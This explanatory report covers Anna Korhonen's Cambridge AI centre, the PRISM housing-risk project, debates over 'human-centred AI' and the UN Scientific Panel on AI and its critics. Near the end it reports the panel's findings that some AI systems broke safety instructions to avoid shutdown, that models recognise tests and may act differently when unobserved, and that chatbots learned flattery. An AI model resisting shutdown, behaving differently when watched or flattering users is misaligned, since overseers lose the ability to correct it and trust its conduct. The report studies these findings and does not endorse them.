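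Goodacre and Gibson recommended limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, along with clearer privacy policies and safety labels. They asked manufacturers to test toys with children before release, and parents to keep the toys in shared rooms. According to The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, they also wanted language model suppliers to deny toymakers access unless they can show that they design ethically. That may be the most practical proposal, since a few suppliers could affect many toys at once.

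The report reached people who could act on it. The Childhood Trust later chaired a meeting at the House of Commons with LEGO, the UK's product safety regulator and the Department for Education's chief scientific adviser, according to the charity's *House of Commons Roundtable Discussion on AI Research*. The participants agreed that toys for young children should never be harmful, but the charity's account mentions no new rule or promise from a manufacturer.

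### Predicting which homes need help

CHIA has a closer tie to PRISM, a project to help councils find social housing tenants at risk before something goes wrong. CHIA's *New AI Project Helps Councils Identify Social Housing Risks Earlier* (2026) announced the project in June. Ronita Bardhan, a professor in Cambridge's architecture department, leads it. The University of Cambridge's *PRISM* lists Debnath, CHIA's executive director, as a co-investigator, but ai@cam's *PRISM* lists Bardhan and Debnath as joint principal investigators. None of these accounts mentions Korhonen.

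The partners are Cambridge City Council and South Cambridgeshire District Council, which manages about 5,500 homes. The University of Cambridge explains how PRISM would give each property a risk score:

- Thermal images from satellites show which buildings lose heat. Bardhan's team has already used them to map energy efficiency across England and Wales.
- Housing records give the type of construction, energy rating, repair history and any reports of damp or mould.
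- "Soft" data, such as fuel poverty, rent arrears and logs of tenants' contacts with the council, indicate who would suffer most from a fault.

Peter Campbell, head of housing at South Cambridgeshire, gave the example of two identical homes with the same crack in an outside wall. One houses a family that is out all day, and the other a disabled tenant who can't leave home and feels the cold far more. PRISM should prioritise the disabled tenant's home. Housing officers would review every alert, and the system would not make decisions about repairs or welfare itself.

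The soft data is the most interesting part of the design and the hardest to get right. Campbell is especially worried about tenants who never contact the council, but contact logs contain the least information about them. A model that treats many calls as a sign of need could push these tenants further down the list, unless the team also treats a lack of contact as a warning. Debnath said that handling personal data safely was harder than building the model. The researchers plan to use anonymised data and say that nobody will be able to trace the results to a named person. But a council needs an address to send someone round, and it already knows who lives there.

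PRISM is one of six projects in a 12-month programme funded by the housing ministry, each of which gets up to £25,000 and help from engineers, according to Government Technology's *University of Cambridge launches Local Government AI Accelerator*. South Cambridgeshire District Council's *Our collaboration with artificial intelligence AI at Cam* describes the goal as a proof of concept rather than a working service. PRISM's value will depend on whether its scores find at-risk tenants whom officers would otherwise have missed, and the project has not yet reported any such result.

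### Caltech and technical safety work

On 5 November 2026, CHIA (2026) announced a three-year agreement with Caltech's Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy. The agreement builds on a climate and social intelligence laboratory that the two universities already share. The centres mainly plan to exchange students, and may add short research visits and summer schools. The announcement includes no budget or commitment to a particular study. Debnath, who already had a visiting post at Caltech, spoke for CHIA. Korhonen's role, if any, is not documented.

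The announcement credits Caltech with expertise in computational social science, explainable AI and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It lists Cambridge's strengths as its range of disciplines and CHIA's two degrees. This fits CHIA's own programme, since none of its nine research themes is devoted to alignment, although CHIA's *Responsible AI* calls for AI that is safe, secure, explainable and under human oversight. But the announcement is a polite description of complementary partners, so it doesn't prove that CHIA lacks alignment researchers.

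Some of CHIA's technical work bears on safety. For example, Maiya, Liu, Debnath and Korhonen studied probes, which are used to read a model's internal activity, and reading that activity is a common approach in alignment research. However, they used probes to grade texts, not to catch a model deceiving its users. Bhatt concentrates on areas such as healthcare and national security, and plans a Trustworthy AI Laboratory at Cambridge. Bhatt's group, which includes four of CHIA's 18 PhD students according to Bhatt's website, mainly studies how people and AI systems make decisions together. That topic overlaps with alignment but leaves out much of it, such as how to control a system more capable than its overseers.

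CHIA's technical safety work seems to be small and to depend heavily on Bhatt. Bhatt probably still works at Cambridge, although MBZUAI's *Umang Bhatt*, a profile from an AI university in Abu Dhabi where Bhatt has an affiliated post, refers to the Cambridge job in the past tense. CHIA still listed Bhatt as an assistant professor and PhD supervisor in late November 2026, and an affiliated post needn't replace a main one.

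## What Korhonen says about human-centred AI, and the UN Panel

Korhonen makes her fullest public argument for human-centred AI in *Humans should be at the heart of AI*, an opinion article of about 500 words that the University of Cambridge published on 3 April 2025. The article contains no data or references and ends by promoting new degrees at CHIA, which she directs, so it is partly an argument for her own centre.

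### The April 2025 article

Korhonen says AI could advance climate science, improve healthcare and direct public services to the people who need them most. But she says current systems struggle with the nuances of human behaviour and social life, and lack the flexibility of human intelligence and its grasp of context. Because they are limited in communication, reasoning and judgement, they can't properly support people in many critical tasks. She also mentions growing concern about bias, misinformation, safety and lost jobs.

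Her remedy is to change how people develop AI, in four ways:

1. Designers should make AI that enhances people's abilities rather than replacing them, reflects their values, and is trustworthy, inclusive and accessible.
2. Researchers should stop treating AI as a purely technical field and draw on the arts and on the social, behavioural, cognitive, clinical and environmental sciences. Korhonen thinks universities are uniquely placed to lead this.
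3. Universities should work with companies, policymakers, charities and community groups to find out what people need, and test AI in real settings.
4. AI students should learn about the social, ethical, environmental and industrial side of their work as well as the technical side.

"Trustworthy" appears only once, and Korhonen doesn't define it. Judging by the rest of the article, she seems to mean AI that works reliably for the people who use it, including communities that developers usually overlook. That leaves open how reliable a system must be, who checks, and what happens when people want different things from it. For example, a council using a risk score for social housing may care most about whether it identifies the right homes, while a tenant may not trust the score without being able to see and correct the data behind it. The phrase "our values" is unclear in the same way, because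 the council and the tenant may have different values.

The article also treats understanding people and serving them as one aim, though understanding people doesn't guarantee serving them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel that includes Korhonen, gives some evidence of this. Extra training made language models up to 51% more persuasive, and people found the models' false claims as convincing as their true ones. Chatbots have also learned to flatter, because people prefer answers that agree with them.

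Korhonen's demand that AI reflect people's values is presumably meant to rule this out. But she doesn't explain what would make a company comply if flattery keeps customers, or what would stop an employer using a helpful tool to cut staff. She mentions policymakers as partners but never mentions regulation. She also doesn't discuss how universities can stay independent of the companies they work with, which is a practical question for the Cambridge centre because it has taken money from Google.

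Her public message has changed little since. In July 2026, after the British Academy elected her, she told CHIA that the centre takes on questions "that no single discipline can answer alone", which repeats her second proposal. She didn't mention what AI can't do, but this was a short statement of thanks, so the omission is weak evidence that she has changed her mind.

### Does AI still lack human flexibility and judgement?

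Korhonen's description of AI's reasoning quickly became outdated. The United Nations panel reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

The panel also notes that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, much earlier than many experts had predicted. It is therefore no longer fair to call reasoning a weakness of AI without qualification.

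These gains also raise doubts about CHIA's premise. The panel attributes recent progress to investment in computing power, new AI methods and specialised training data. It doesn't mention psychology or the arts. Those subjects may still help with the problems Korhonen cares about, but AI has become much better at reasoning without the "fundamental shift" she called for.

Korhonen's point about consistency is better supported. *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of a system that can solve a complex differential equation and then rank 2.11 above 2.9. The United Nations panel also lists reliability, factual accuracy and performance across human languages and cultures among AI's remaining limitations.

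None of these tests measures the ability Korhonen emphasises most, which is to understand social situations and judge what matters in them. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, but nobody can check in the same way whether a chatbot responded well to a grieving person. Her claim about social judgement could therefore still be right, but the article gives no evidence for it, and such a broad claim needs retesting with each generation of models.

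Her proposals depend less on AI's weaknesses than the article implies. An AI system that reasons better than its users could do more good or more harm, so whom it served would matter even more.

### Olivia Guest's objection

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, doubts that "human-centred AI" is a distinct kind of AI. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), Guest argues that all AI involves human cognition, whatever its designers intend. The paper doesn't mention Korhonen or CHIA. Guest published the final version in *Behavioral Sciences* in April 2026.

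Guest defines AI as a relationship between people and a technology that appears to do some of their mental work. This covers far more than computers. An alarm clock counts, because it took over the work of the "knocker-upper", who woke people for their shifts. Guest then sorts these relationships into three types by their effect on people:

| Type | Effect | Guest's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Beneficial: people gain or extend a skill | An abacus; a camera |
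| Replacement | Neutral: people lose nothing important | A calculator, for an adult who can already add |
| Displacement | Harmful: people lose a skill or never learn it | A calculator, for a child who can't add yet; an LLM that writes essays |

Guest classifies relationships rather than machines because, as the calculator example shows, the same device can be harmless to one person and harmful to another. Nobody can therefore certify a device as human-centred when it is made. This is a problem for Korhonen's first proposal, which puts the responsibility on design.

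Guest is also concerned that when a chatbot writes an essay, the user doesn't see the people behind it, such as the programmers, the writers of the training text and the low-paid workers who help to refine the answers. Guest thinks a field that calls itself human-centred should start with these people. It should also act when technology displaces skills, and recognise that values such as transparency last only as long as people keep fighting for them.

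The weakest part of the argument is its verdict on current AI. Guest classes LLMs for essay writing, image generators for art and chatbots for companionship as displacement in every case. This is hard to reconcile with the calculator example, where the effect depends on the user. If the same is true of LLMs, some people should gain from using one. The categories are also unclear. Guest labels the adult's calculator as replacement in the table, but at one point in the text calls it "likely enhancement".

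An experiment described by the United Nations panel suggests that design makes a difference. Nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics with or without AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with no AI, but worse in a later test without AI. Those with an AI tutor that gave hints and guided them through the steps did 127% better in practice, with less harm to their later test results. These findings support both Guest's view that chatbots can displace learning and Korhonen's view that a better design can help.

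A defender of CHIA could also point to its work with Quechua speakers. The project's speech recogniser turns speech into text for people who mostly can't write their own language, so they probably don't lose a skill by using it. The volunteers who recorded and checked the speech are also a visible part of the project, which partly answers Guest's complaint about hidden labour. But one project doesn't show that AI from a human-centred institute generally enhances people's skills. CHIA would have to measure that for each system and group of users.

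Guest also believes that some human thinking, including science, can't be automated, and rejects benchmarks as evidence that machines think like people. The Olympiad results are harder to dismiss than most benchmark scores, because a proof is valid or invalid regardless of how closely its author resembles a person. Guest could still answer that people set the problems, and that deciding which problems are worth solving is also part of science.

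### Human-like intelligence as a yardstick

Bhatt co-wrote the August 2026 *Science* article with Stephen Cave, Korhonen's co-director at the Institute for Technology and Humanity. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) explains that the article is about the legacy of the Turing Test, which a machine passes if it can imitate a person convincingly. Researchers gave it up as a formal test years ago, but Bhatt and his co-authors think its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes debates about superintelligence. They suggest three other questions to ask about an AI system.

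The first is whether the AI's strengths and weaknesses suit the job. The second is whether people become more capable by working with it, or rely on it too much and lose skills. The third is whether using it is good for society as a whole, taking into account people who never use it and effects that take years to appear.

Korhonen's article would do well on the last two questions, because she also wants AI to strengthen people's abilities and benefit whole communities. The conflict is over the first question, because she faults AI for lacking "the flexibility and contextual understanding of human intelligence", which makes the human mind the standard. That is the wrong standard for many jobs. A model that detects heat loss in satellite images needs to assess roofs accurately, and human flexibility would add little.

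A defender of CHIA can reply that AI may need to understand people without having to resemble them. A speech recogniser has to handle hesitation, slang and regional accents, but it doesn't have to process speech the way a person does. On that reading, nearly all of Korhonen's article would still hold despite the *Science* critique.

### Korhonen's seat on the UN Panel

The UN General Assembly agreed by consensus in August 2025 to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It can't make rules or recommend particular policies, and it doesn't cover military uses. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), explains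 that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. They serve for three years. The selection took account of expertise, gender, geography and government nominations, so a seat reflects more than scientific standing.

The UN lists Korhonen under Finland, although panel members serve in a personal capacity. She told the University of Cambridge that the appointment "aligns closely" with her research on "responsible, human-centred AI" and its use in sustainable development. Another panel member, the ETH Zurich computer scientist Menna El-Assady, said in UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* that the panel wanted humans to be central to decision-making.

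The panel first met in March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report represents a "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point", so none of its findings can be treated as Korhonen's own opinion.

The United Nations panel nevertheless drew on her research in its passages on language. It estimates that over 1,000 languages have the social, digital and data foundations for proper inclusion in AI but remain unserved. The estimate comes from a study of 6,003 languages by Occhini, Korhonen and colleagues, and the panel also adapted a map from her EQUATE project. Its use of her work does not show that she wrote the passages.

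One of the panel's examples of the language gap is Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in English. Safety tests in English only could therefore miss dangers to speakers of other languages.

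The United Nations (2026) press release led with a broader warning that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel is most worried about agents, AI systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. It reports that in laboratory tests some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. The panel concludes that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems don't yet exist.

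One partial remedy it discusses is to train a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. The probes that Korhonen and Maiya's team used to grade texts work on similar principles and need the same access to a model's internals.

The panel also questions a common safeguard in human-centred AI, having a person review what the system does. It says that putting a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, doesn't automatically improve the outcome, and that people should concentrate on cases that are uncertain, depend heavily on context or call for ethical judgement. This goes further than Korhonen, who calls for "human insight at every stage" in her article without saying where it would be most useful.

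### Criticism of the panel's independence

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel hadn't shown that it was independent (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). They pointed out that the panel names its donors but not how much they gave or on what conditions. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. The panel had also published no declarations of its members' interests.

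The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, which all have a direct stake in AI. These members add to the panel's knowledge of how companies build AI, but their presence makes public declarations of interest more important.

Tucker and colleagues also objected to the panel's methods. They said the panel warns against letting developers assess their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. It is supposed to record scientific disagreement, yet it presents a consensus. Its emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research of some prominent members, and it doesn't explain how it chose its priorities. Tucker and colleagues said plainly that none of this was evidence of capture, and they didn't mention Korhonen. One of them, Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel,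 so the criticism came partly from a supporter of the idea.

They asked the panel to publish its methods, deliberations and disagreements. They also wanted public declarations of interest, a standing committee on conflicts, and pooled funding that no single government could tie to a particular result. These are reasonable requests. The European Medicines Agency, for example, already publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database.

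Part of the problem goes back to the panel's creation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution that didn't specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure.

Another critique, Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, attacks the panel's definition of AI. It argues that describing what AI systems can do draws attention away from the people who make them do it. Guest makes a similar complaint about AI in general. The article's criticism is only partly fair to the panel, which says elsewhere that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms".

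The UN had addressed some of the concerns about independence before the report appeared. Its FAQ says that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that the UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings. The second point answers a worry that officials might edit the science. But Tucker and colleagues wanted public disclosure, and members can disclose their interests to the UN without the public seeing them.

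On 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that a Byline Times investigation had found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after the investigation. Publishing members' declarations before the panel's first comprehensive report, due in 2027, would let readers judge those ties.
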